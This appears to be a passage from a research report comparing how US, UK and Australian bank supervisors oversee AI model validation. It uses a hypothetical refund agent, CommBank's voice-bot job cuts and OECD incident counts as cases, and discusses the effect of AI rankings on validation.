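Both systems could run on the same vendor's model, but the agent looks riskier on most of the other factors because of what the bank lets it do. Classifying AI this way is sensible, and it makes a system's tier easier to check because an examiner who doubts the bank's classification can look up the agent's permissions in the refund tool without understanding the model.

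The bank still makes the first judgement, so a manager in a hurry might describe the agent as an assistant. A less obvious problem arises after the pilot, when an employee stops approving every refund. The agent then goes from having what examiners call a human in the loop to having at most a human on the loop, meaning someone who monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster says a bank may reassess a system after a material change, and this is clearly one. If nobody reassesses the agent, it will run alone under an approval that assumed a person would check every refund.

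"Practical ability" is hard to achieve when an agent handles many conversations. An agent with 100,000 conversations a year has about 274 a day, and reading them all at ten minutes each would take staff about 46 hours a day. A human on the loop would have to rely on samples and automatic alerts, so an examiner should ask how quickly an alert reaches someone who can stop the agent.

### What an examiner could ask to see

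The table lists evidence about the refund agent for some of the framework's components. The OCC did not write this list. The last column shows what the bank's records might look like if managers had rushed the launch, for a ranking or any other reason.

| Component | Evidence | Possible sign of a rushed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A statement of what the agent may and may not do, and the settings of its tools | The refund tool accepts requests above $50 |
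| Model risk management | The validation report and the names of its writers | The developers wrote it, or it postdates the launch |
| Testing | Test cases, failures and dated pass marks | The team chose the pass marks after seeing the results |
| Performance monitoring | Error rates and alerts for rare, serious failures | The bank tracks only hours saved |
| Operational resilience | Records of a drill in which staff suspended the agent | Nobody has tried to switch it off |
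| Vendor risk | Notices of model changes and the results of retesting | The vendor changed the model and nobody retested the agent |
| Independent challenge | Reviewers' objections and what the bank did about them | Managers overruled every objection |

The permitted-use statement is probably the most useful document for a validator, who can test each sentence in it. Morrison Foerster says it may also cover who or what can call on the agent, which data it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend it.

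The framework's flexibility on model risk management could help or hurt validators. Some principles for conventional models "may be instructive", but a bank can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the system's possible consequences, how fast it changes, how variable its output is and how much it depends on a vendor. One bank could conclude that an agent whose model changes every two months needs validation every two months. Another could conclude that it can't validate a vendor's model in any depth and should do less. The OCC leans toward the first bank's approach when the stakes are high, since it says more consequential uses may warrant more independent validation. It also sees a case for tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight.

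The framework's approach to monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An agent that answers 99.9% of customers correctly would look excellent on average even if some of its wrong answers disclosed other people's account details. The Evident index does little to encourage firms to monitor the rare failures that an examiner might ask about.

The resilience component also covers outside agents that use the bank's channels. A customer might tell a personal AI assistant to get a fee refunded, and the assistant could make the same request in dozens of conversations within minutes. A validation team that tests the bank's own agent only on human customers, who tire and give up, would miss this case.

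Separate guidance covers vendor risk. In September 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union supervisor proposed replacing their 2023 guidance with a less prescriptive version, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities, so a bank could not excuse a wrongful refusal by blaming the vendor's model.

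The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent pays out money by mistake, examiners should treat the loss as an operational risk, as they would if a clerk had made the payment. This avoids duplicate paperwork. But if ten agents depend on one vendor's model, a single update could break all of them on the same day, and an examiner who reviews each agent under a different heading might not notice the shared dependence. Morrison Foerster says a bank may report concentrations internally, which would help examiners see this risk if the bank does so.

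### The questions examiners were already asking

Examiners began inspecting AI before the framework was in place. In May 2025, regulators told the Government Accountability Office that they had conducted some examinations focused on AI. By June 2026, supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. They asked whether AI systems could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether the bank could shut them down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. The sources said the supervisors only wanted to understand how banks use AI.

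The questions had become more specific by October. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were asking banks about advanced models, including whether they used Chinese technology, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Recent hacks involving AI agents had increased concern.

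These questions are mostly about security and control. Neither account mentions validation before launch, although general questions about controls and governance may well have covered it. Supervisors worried about a cyberattack on the financial system will understandably spend less time on whether a chatbot miscounts the days in a refund deadline. A bank under ranking pressure is more likely to neglect errors of that kind.

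The shutdown question matters for validation because a validator's objection has little effect if nobody can switch the system off. The American Banker column on the gaps in SR 26-2 suggests another useful question, which is whether the bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call. An examiner can ask this in a minute, and a bank that has launched agents faster than it has recorded them will struggle to answer.

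### State examiners

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published a playbook for inspecting AI, with questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Like the OCC's framework, the playbook is optional for examiners.

Most of these banks are small. The umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, counts 3,472 of them with $8.38 trillion in assets, a third of the industry's total. They average about $2.4 billion each, far below the $30 billion above which SR 26-2 mainly applies. The playbook could therefore matter most at banks to which the federal guidance on models hardly applies. It matters less for the ranked banks, because JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Capital One run national banks, which the OCC supervises, though Goldman Sachs's main American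 bank has a New York charter.

State regulators are the main supervisors of insurers, and they ask about validation directly. Twelve states have been testing a set of AI questions since March 2026, some during examinations already planned and others as a one-off questionnaire, according to the minutes of the NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the regulators want to understand a system's purpose, data, validation procedures, risk classification and change history. The association planned two rounds of public comment before considering a final version at its autumn meeting. If many states adopt the questions, the questions could partly make up for the lack of a separate component for model-risk staff in the Evident insurance index.

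### How far examiners can push

Examiners can ask a bank for a validation report more easily than they can make it produce one. To compel a bank to act, they usually issue a matter requiring attention, a formal notice of a problem that the bank has to correct. Under an OCC regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, they can't issue one for "non-compliance" with guidance, although they can cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. SR 26-2 doesn't provide such an example for AI agents.

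The OCC and the FDIC went further in October 2025, when they proposed to define "unsafe or unsound practice" and revise the rules for these notices so that supervision would focus on material financial risks, according to the law firm DWT. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the agencies have now made the rule final and that the OCC has rewritten its internal manuals to match.

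The Federal Reserve softened a different penalty, the loss of the "well managed" status that a large bank needs to expand freely. It rates large banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and a bank used to lose the status if it received one "Deficient-1" rating. Under the change described in PwC's *Our Take* (2025), a bank can keep the status despite one such rating. Weak validation of AI would presumably count under governance and controls, so a bank with sound capital and liquidity now risks less by neglecting validation.

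Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, argues that supervisors had been looking at too much. He says box-ticking can distract examiners and executives from risks that could bring down a bank (PYMNTS, *OCC and FDIC Set New Test for Unsafe Bank Practices*). He has also complained that examiners want to cite everything, "including the kitchen sink", and pointed to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after supervisors identified its problems but did not make it act on them (Starling Trust).

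Gould is right that a bank with 60 open findings may fix the easy ones first. The Silicon Valley Bank example supports acting faster on serious findings, and shorter lists might help with that. The example is a weaker argument for requiring examiners to show material financial risk when they inspect AI. Interest-rate risk, which sank that bank, was well understood, but nobody yet knows which small faults in agents lead to large losses, so examiners will often have to wait for the evidence.

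The refund agent shows where the new test is weakest. Suppose the bank launched it without validation, and it wrongly refunds $50 in 1% of its 100,000 conversations a year. The bank loses $50,000, which is immaterial to any bank in the Evident index. If the agent instead wrongly refuses 1,000 customers, the bank saves money. In either case, an examiner would have trouble calling the practice unsafe on financial grounds. The examiner would have a better case if the agent broke a law, for example by omitting a notice that customers must receive when they dispute a payment, or if the bank had let it make transfers of any size. Otherwise, the examiner can raise the problem with managers, who may not agree to fix it.

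Supervision is therefore likely to be strongest for systems that could seriously damage a bank and weakest for those that cause many customers small losses. Some harmless systems would also get little supervision, and examining all of them would waste a lot of time. But few errors by customer-service agents will ever be large enough to count as a material risk.

The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these policies and warns that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of risks from AI, Law360 reports. The argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, because an examiner who waits for a material loss will act too late.

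Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued before the framework was published that examiners already had a good template. The framework gives his view some support, because the OCC builds on examiners' existing work on models, technology, compliance and operations. But Harker and the senator are largely concerned with different problems, since examiners can ask excellent questions and still lack the power to insist on a remedy.

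Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because examination findings are confidential. Examiners may have persuaded several banks, or none, to delay an agent. Based on the public evidence, the fourth step is more likely to hold for customer-service agents than for systems that handle large payments.

An examiner may do best to start with the bank's own rules. The OCC says that AI risks should be managed "according to the bank's risk management framework". If that framework requires independent validation before launch, an examiner can ask why the refund agent never had it. Executives can change that requirement, so the examiner should also ask for the previous version.

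## The UK guidance: SS1/23

A validator at a large British bank can still cite SS1/23, the supervisory statement containing the PRA's model risk principles, as a reason not to launch an untested agent. The statement took effect in May 2024 and, like the American guidance, isn't binding. It doesn't mention generative AI, but its definition of a model is broad enough to include it, and it doesn't exempt agents.

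### What counts as a model

For the PRA, a model is any quantitative technique that draws on theory from fields such as statistics, economics or finance to turn input into output, which can be "quantitative or qualitative". A language model uses statistics to turn one text into another, so a British bank can't easily argue that its chatbot isn't a model, as an American bank could under SR 11-7.

The PRA chose the wider definition to include AI with qualitative output, such as recommendation systems in client services. It gave this reason in *PS6/23* (2023), its policy statement in reply to several banks and other respondents who had asked about the definition during the consultation.

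It is not always clear what SS1/23 covers. Its principles concern models whose output informs business decisions, so they probably don't cover a tool that tidies up an employee's emails. An agent also relies on ordinary software, such as a refund tool that follows fixed rules. The PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to such software if it is complex and matters to the bank's decisions.

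### The five principles

The table applies each principle to the customer-service agent that refunds fees and blocks cards. The last column is illustrative.

| Principle | What the PRA expects | For the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and classification | A complete inventory, with every model in a risk tier | The bank records what the agent is for and when validators last tested it |
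| Governance | A board that decides how much model risk to accept, and a senior manager who answers for the framework | The board sets a tolerance for errors by customer-facing AI |
| Development, implementation and use | Regular tests of data, assumptions and results | Developers test refund requests just above and below the limit |
| Independent validation | Review by people outside development, then monitoring and revalidation | Validators run their own tests and repeat them when the vendor changes the model |
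| Mitigants | Procedures for models that perform badly | An employee approves every refund until developers fix the fault |

A model's tier, which depends on its materiality and complexity, determines how thoroughly validators review it. The PRA's measures of materiality include the number of customers a model affects and its possible effect on the bank's solvency. Refunds of €50 could never threaten a large bank's solvency, but the agent handles 100,000 conversations a year. It is also complex by the PRA's criteria, which include the use of unstructured data and how hard a model's behaviour is to predict. A British bank therefore has more reason to put the agent in a high tier than an American examiner has to call its errors a material financial risk. The bank assigns the tier itself, but the PRA expects validators to reassess it.

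Validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in its approval. The PRA expects banks to show this through separate reporting lines and to give validators access to the board. A bank that merged its validation team into its AI development group would depart from the principles. If a bank lent a validator to the launch team for three months, that person could no longer review the agent.

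The PRA holds banks responsible for models they buy. A bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has passed validation to the bank's own standard, and should also validate how it uses the model. In the policy statement, the PRA concedes that vendors don't have to disclose proprietary information, and asks only for enough documentation to validate the bank's use.

### Use before validation or outside approved limits

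A bank makes what the PRA calls an exception when it uses a model before validating it or for something other than its intended purpose. For example, if a bank builds an assistant to help staff look up mortgage rules and then lets customers ask it for advice, the second use is an exception even if validators approved the first.

For material models, the PRA expects a bank to decide which exceptions it would allow and to have a formally approved policy for handling them. Each exception should be temporary, and senior management and other stakeholders should know about and support it. The PRA counts validation staff among these stakeholders, so a launch team that wants an exception presumably needs their support.

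This is stricter than the American allowance for an urgent business need, but the PRA doesn't define "temporary" or list acceptable reasons for an exception. A bank that wanted to announce a new credit model in time for an AI ranking could in principle request one, but its managers would have to persuade the people whose work they wanted to postpone. The PRA also softened this part after the consultation, removing three detailed clauses on escalation because respondents found them too prescriptive.

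### The senior manager who answers for the framework

Each bank should name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk management. This person must hold a senior management function, a role that requires individual approval from the regulators, and the bank must record the responsibility in the person's statement of duties. Respondents to the consultation expected this person to be the chief risk officer in most cases. A bank can divide the role among several people, who can delegate tasks but remain accountable.

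The senior manager's duties may include ensuring effective challenge, independent validation and sufficient resources. If a bank moves ten validators into AI development and a backlog builds up, the PRA knows whom to ask. This gives the chief risk officer a personal reason to resist the move. The American guidance has no counterpart. That personal reason may not be enough when the chief executive wants the AI launched. No senior manager is publicly known to have faced a penalty over weak validation of AI.

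Banks also have to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, show the results to their boards, and give them to the PRA on request. A bank that rushed its validation would have to either admit this in the self-assessment or leave it out.

### Which firms fall outside

SS1/23 applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have approval to use their own models to calculate the regulatory capital they must hold against losses. Ranked banks such as Lloyds and HSBC have this approval, but many smaller banks don't. The PRA originally proposed to include every bank, but narrowed the scope because it had not yet decided which small firms would qualify for simpler rules. It promised an update later.

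Banks without approval must still manage the risks of their models, and a separate statement covers the models they use for stress tests. But a small digital bank can let all its customers use an AI agent without any detailed PRA guidance on how to validate it. SS1/23 also excludes the UK branches of foreign banks.

The PRA explicitly excludes insurers from SS1/23, and no other PRA statement sets comparable expectations for every model an insurer uses. Insurers that calculate their capital requirements with an internal model must validate that model under the Solvency II regime, but that requirement doesn't cover a chatbot that handles claims. British insurers therefore have less regulatory guidance than banks on keeping validators, and they also have less to gain in Evident's ranking by doing so.

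### What changed in 2026

The PRA revised SS1/23 on 23 April 2026, six days after the American agencies replaced SR 11-7, but changed only one paragraph. The new wording, marked up in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), states that the expectations are not conditions for approval of an internal capital model. A bank that gets its first approval has 12 months to meet them. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes the amendment as a clarification of existing policy.

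The PRA also told banks with approval to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of the separate statement, which removed some duplicated work. Neither amendment concerns AI or changes the definition of a model, the expectations on validation or the range of firms covered.

### What supervisors found in 2025

Chief risk officers from 21 firms attended two sessions on AI in October 2025, according to the PRA (2025). The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), describe several weaknesses that supervisors had found in a review of how firms govern AI.

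Some firms didn't follow their own policies on tiers. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the inventory lists some as low. Validators review models in lower tiers less thoroughly, so an error in the inventory can reduce testing without anyone deciding to. The supervisors also pointed out that a firm may use the same technique in many portfolios, which makes the combined risk larger than each model's tier suggests.

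The PRA suggested that checking a model every six months may not be enough if it keeps adjusting itself. At that interval, the example agent would handle about 50,000 conversations between checks. If a vendor's update raised its failure rate to 1% just after a check, about 500 customers would get a wrong result before the next one. Firms mostly linked how often they monitored a model to its tier, but their policies generally set no numerical limits.

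Testing could also overstate how well a model will perform, because developers often use clean, carefully selected data and then release the model into messier conditions. The usual practice of holding back part of the data for testing doesn't solve this if the whole dataset is unlike the bank's customers.

The PRA was especially critical of popular techniques for explaining a model's decisions. These estimate how much each input contributed, but they assume the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. Income and spending, for example, tend to rise together. In the PRA's research, one combination of technique and model ranked an input second when its true rank was 36th. A validator who trusted that explanation could investigate the wrong input and approve a model that relies on an unsuitable one.

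The supervisors recommended setting the bank's risk appetite before deployment, with measurable triggers for revalidation. They also suggested a pre-approved fallback model and a kill switch for extreme cases.

These findings mostly concern predictive machine learning. The slides don't discuss generative AI or agents separately, and techniques that rank inputs are of little use for a chatbot's prose. The slides also don't give the number of firms with each weakness. Heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies gave a similar account that month at a meeting hosted by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Oliver Wyman (2025) reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation. It described the firms as still working towards full compliance with SS1/23, 17 months after the guidance took effect.

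Neither account attributes these problems to rankings. One would also expect misfiled models and infrequent checks if AI simply spread faster than banks updated their procedures.

### What firms reported in 2026

In October, the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey was voluntary and ran from 5 June to 31 July (PRA, 2026). *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey, which covered a different set of firms. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems the firms reported.

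Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those firms, 80% had deployed at least one agent, and another 14% planned to within a year. The table shows approximate numbers of firms, calculated from the percentages. A firm can appear in more than one row.

| What the agents do | Share of firms | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
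| Act with some independence, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The 80% probably overstates how common agents are, because firms with more AI had more reason to complete the long version. If none of the other 91 firms had an agent, the share would be 43%.

Agents that deal with customers are still fairly unusual. About 17 firms used them for automated customer communications, and that number would rise to 36 if every firm carried out its plans for the next year. No more than 9% of firms expected to let agents make payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers within that time. A firm whose agent issues refunds by itself would therefore be ahead of most of the industry.

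Many more firms have policies for AI than carry out checks on it. While 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews of their systems and tests for data leaks.

Firms also have a limited understanding of the systems they buy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. A bank that accepted these assurances without checking them would fall short of SS1/23.

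The survey also covered insurers, investment firms and others to which SS1/23 doesn't apply, so its results don't show how many banks fall short. Evident ranks only a few dozen banks and insurers worldwide, so most of the 196 firms surveyed can't have been ranked. Weak monitoring appears to be common among unranked firms, which suggests that ranking pressure is at most one of several causes of weak controls. A breakdown by ranked and unranked firms would be more informative.

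### Do the principles leave firms guessing?

Critics object that a bank can't work out from general principles what to do about a particular AI system. Deloitte's *From principle to practice* notes that SS1/23 makes no specific reference to AI, so banks have to apply its general text. That text doesn't specify how many test conversations an agent needs, or whether a vendor's unannounced update counts as a material change.

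Some of its terms also fit generative AI poorly. The PRA expects a bank that uses an unvalidated material model to apply a "post-model adjustment", a correction to the output for known weaknesses. If a new credit model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can assume 4% to be safe. A bank can't add a margin like this to a chatbot's wrong answer. The nearest equivalent is probably to have a person approve each reply, but a bank has to work this out for itself, and a manager in a hurry could settle for an on-screen disclaimer.

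The authorities reply that firms mostly haven't asked for more. In the consultation on SS1/23, 11 of the 26 respondents commented on AI, and they broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, although one wanted practical examples of how to explain a model. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, and Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, repeated the argument in a letter to ministers on 1 April 2026 (Breeden and Woods, 2026). They reported that most participants in three further roundtables in late 2025, for UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers, did not yet see a need for detailed guidance or rules on AI.

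The letter also notes that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI in the principles, and says the PRA will build on them during 2026 using examples of good practice. The approach remains "technology-agnostic", so the same principles apply to every kind of model, but Breeden and Woods are keeping it under review. They planned to repeat the three roundtables in 2026, but by early December there was no public summary of a repeat and no sign of a more substantial revision of SS1/23.

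The reply is reasonable, since detailed rules would become outdated as quickly in the UK as in the US. But the participants came from the firms that would have to follow any new rules, and executives have more to gain from flexible guidance than validators do. The PRA also has its own reasons to avoid adding requirements, because ministers had asked it for a plan to enable safe AI innovation and for annual reports on how its approach had supported AI-driven growth.

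The FCA has gone further. In July it reviewed AI in retail finance after MPs criticised the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). In October, its *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from firms' live tests. Examples seem the best answer to the objection, because they can show a bank what adequate testing looks like without prescribing a method that will soon be out of date. The PRA could publish an example for an agent that takes actions on customers' accounts.

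### Comparing British and American banks

Evident scores British and American banks on the same indicators with the same weights, so the ranking gives them similar incentives. But the British guidance, SS1/23, applies to a bank's AI agents, while the current American guidance, SR 26-2, excludes them. If ranking pressure weakens validation where supervisors allow it, validation of agents should have weakened more at ranked American banks than at ranked British ones since April 2026.

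This comparison wouldn't be enough, because American banks might have reduced their testing in response to the softer guidance even without a ranking. A researcher would also need unranked banks in both countries. The table gives invented figures for the share of new agents that banks validated before launch.

| Banks | Before April 2026 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, ranked | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
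| US, unranked | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| UK, ranked | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| UK, unranked | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

Among ranked banks, the American share fell by 15 points more than the British share. But it also fell by 8 points more among unranked banks, a difference the ranking can't have caused. The remaining 7 points are the estimate of how much more harm the ranking does under the weaker guidance.

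Differences between the banks could distort the result. The biggest American banks have larger technology budgets than most British ones. Comparing each bank with its own past removes a constant difference in size, but if the American banks also sped up their launches in 2026 to cut costs, their validators would fall behind for that reason. Most unranked banks are small, and many small British banks fall outside SS1/23, so the researcher would have to find unranked ones with approval for internal models.

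SS1/23 and SR 26-2 differ in enforcement as well as coverage. Law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live expectation "with enforcement bite", while American banks face no criticism merely for departing from SR 26-2. Both texts cover credit scorecards, so scorecards could help separate the effects of the two differences. If American banks cut back on validating scorecards as much as agents, weaker enforcement is the more likely cause, but if they cut back only on agents, the more likely cause is that SR 26-2 excludes them.

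The period for a clean comparison is also short. Banks had few agents before April 2026, and it was unclear whether SR 11-7 covered them. Less than seven months later, the OCC's November framework for examiners may have narrowed the gap between the countries. The index also includes only a handful of British banks, so one reorganisation at a bank such as Lloyds, which climbed 12 places in 2025, could change the British average.

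Many of these banks operate in both countries. The PRA intends SS1/23 to apply across a British group, including its overseas branches and subsidiaries, so HSBC's American business comes under both sets of guidance. An American bank's UK subsidiary can also fall under SS1/23 if it has its own approval. A single worldwide validation policy would hide the effect of the guidance. But if an American bank validated an agent fully for its UK subsidiary and only lightly at home, that would be unusually good evidence that guidance matters, because the bank's budget and rank would be the same in both cases.

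Supervisors could find out more easily than anyone else how many AI agents banks launched before validating them. Under SS1/23, each bank should record in its model inventory when validators last reviewed a model, what they found and which fixes are outstanding. The PRA has already examined inventories that firms submitted, so it could count the British cases without running another survey. The American agencies would first have to ask their banks to keep the same records for agents.

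## Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and the count of AI failures in finance

Banks seldom publicise AI launches that go wrong, but a union exposed one at CommBank. In June 2025 the bank, then fifth in the Evident index, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. In late July it said 45 call-centre jobs were no longer needed. On 21 August it withdrew the cuts and apologised. Evident ranked the bank fourth later that year and again in 2026.

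### What happened to the calls

The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said that automating simple queries would free its staff for harder ones. Reuters (2025) reported that the bank confirmed the 45 job cuts on 29 July. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, counted 90 job cuts in total but blamed the bot for only these 45.

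CommBank claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI then it backtracked*. Union members said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). Neither side appears to have published weekly call figures, so the size of the increase is unknown.

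According to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", but it didn't say what those were. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reported that managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

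The 45 workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. At the bank's annual meeting, one of them, Kathryn Sullivan, said some of the jobs the bank offered back were different from the old ones. She had spent several years writing scripts for a bank chatbot and testing its answers. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, told the meeting, "We made a mistake" (SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*).

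### A wrong forecast, a faulty bot or a poor staffing decision

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have answered, but customers made 3,000 more calls for other reasons, staff would have had 1,000 more calls a week to answer than before. The bank would still have needed those staff even though the bot worked as intended.

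Even if the reduction of 2,000 calls was real, it would not obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or roughly a working week for nine people. Each call would have to last 51 minutes to occupy 45 full-time staff for 38 hours. This doesn't prove that the bank miscalculated, because the bot may also have shortened the calls that still reached staff, and some of the jobs may have been part-time. But an independent reviewer would probably have asked how the bank got from 2,000 calls to 45 jobs.

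A change of 2,000 calls a week is also hard to detect at a bank this size. By July 2026 CommBank was handling more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*). That is about 460,000 a week, so 2,000 would be 0.4% of them, though a larger share of phone calls alone. Ordinary weekly variation could easily hide a change that small or produce one by chance.

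The public evidence best fits a wrong forecast that led to a poor staffing decision. The bank had at most about eight weeks of data from the live bot when it announced the cuts. A fault in the bot remains possible, because nobody has published how often it misunderstood callers or sent them to the wrong specialist. Frequent errors would have increased call volume by making some customers call again.

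Validation before launch would probably have missed the problem. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes testing a system's components, validating the system before deployment and then confirming that it still performs as expected. The first two steps can show whether a bot recognises a request to replace a lost card, but not how many customers will call in August. The third, outcome testing after launch, was the most likely to catch the error. The bank could have sent a random half of callers to the bot and the rest through the old system, then compared how much staff time each group needed. An overall rise in calls would have affected both groups equally. The bank would still have needed a forecast of total demand before it cut any jobs.

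However, validators may never have seen the calculation behind the job cuts. A bank can validate a bot carefully and leave the staffing forecast to the managers who want the savings. CommBank said it was reviewing its internal processes, but it hasn't publicly explained what it changed.

### Did the ranking play a part?

No public evidence connects the voice bot or the job cuts to ranking pressure. CommBank's 2025 report includes its successive Evident ranks in a timeline of AI milestones that omits the voice bot, but the timeline is publicity and doesn't show that the rankings influenced either decision.

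The job cuts would hardly have raised the bank's score. Evident counts AI staff partly as a share of the workforce, and removing 45 non-AI employees from about 37,000 in Australia would increase that share by only about 0.1% in relative terms. A published reduction in calls might have earned some credit under Leadership. But the bank made its claim about call volumes to the union, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, which would be an odd choice if it were trying to impress a ranking's publisher.

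Cost is a more plausible motive. SBS reports that chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank's record profit of A$10.1 billion could have been higher if it had made better use of AI. Firms outside Evident's bank index have reversed similar decisions. Information Age reports that Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots, and that IBM did the same in human resources.

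The failure doesn't seem to have hurt CommBank's rank either. The bank moved up a place within months, and it came second in Transparency in 2026. A mistake that affected 45 jobs may not deserve much weight in a ranking of a whole bank, but the index has no indicator that would reliably record a more serious failure.

### What the Australian regulator found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. It reviewed AI at a group of large firms in late 2025 and reported the results in an open letter on 30 April 2026. The letter contained APRA's first published expectations specifically about AI, according to *APRA's AI letter*, an analysis by the law firm Clayton Utz. Until then, APRA had treated AI as a risk that its existing standards covered.

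APRA (2026) found that all the firms were adopting AI, but that their checks on whether systems and controls work, known as assurance, were not keeping pace. Firms relied on samples and one-off tests, although models can change or deteriorate after launch. Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would catch such problems promptly. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, so they often did their work after deployment.

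Many boards were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge managers. They also relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not give enough attention to unpredictable model behaviour or to how a system failure would affect critical operations.

APRA now expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI, assess risks before deployment, and monitor systems continuously, in proportion to how critical they are. It also expects risk and audit teams to be able to test AI independently. Firms that fail to control AI risks adequately face "stronger supervisory action" and possibly enforcement. APRA's message is much firmer than the one American banks received the same month in SR 26-2.

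These findings are some of the best public evidence that testing has fallen behind deployment at large financial firms, but they don't show that rankings caused it. APRA named no firms and gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether CommBank, ranked fourth, tests AI better or worse than ANZ, ranked 45th. APRA, which supervises Australian banks, also warned that "failing to embrace AI may put businesses at a strategic disadvantage", so the banks hear from both APRA and Evident that they shouldn't fall behind.

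The regulator has since widened its work. Its August corporate plan included AI governance (Cueto, 2026, *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*), and its 2027 stress test will model disruption from AI for the first time (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*). The test should help show whether the financial system could withstand a large failure, but it is unlikely to show whether a bank tested its chatbot. A review by ASIC, the conduct regulator, may show more about that, because it will examine how banks' use of AI affects customers (iTnews, *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*).

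### Eight times as many incidents

One case can't show whether failures are becoming more common. Deloitte reports that the yearly number of AI incidents in financial services increased nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. Its data come from an OECD monitor that finds events in news reports and uses language models to classify them.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Deloitte's figure includes both, so some of the "incidents" it counts caused no harm.

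The definition can also cover harm that doesn't involve a bank's own AI, such as when a criminal clones a customer's voice and persuades a relative to transfer money. But if a bank's AI agent wrongly refuses 1,000 small refunds and no journalist finds out, the monitor won't include them.

The monitor's models might classify the job cuts linked to CommBank's voice bot as a breach of labour rights, as a hazard or as unrelated. They might also count the story more than once, because the cuts, the reversal and the annual meeting were weeks or months apart. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, although another model tries to group similar events.

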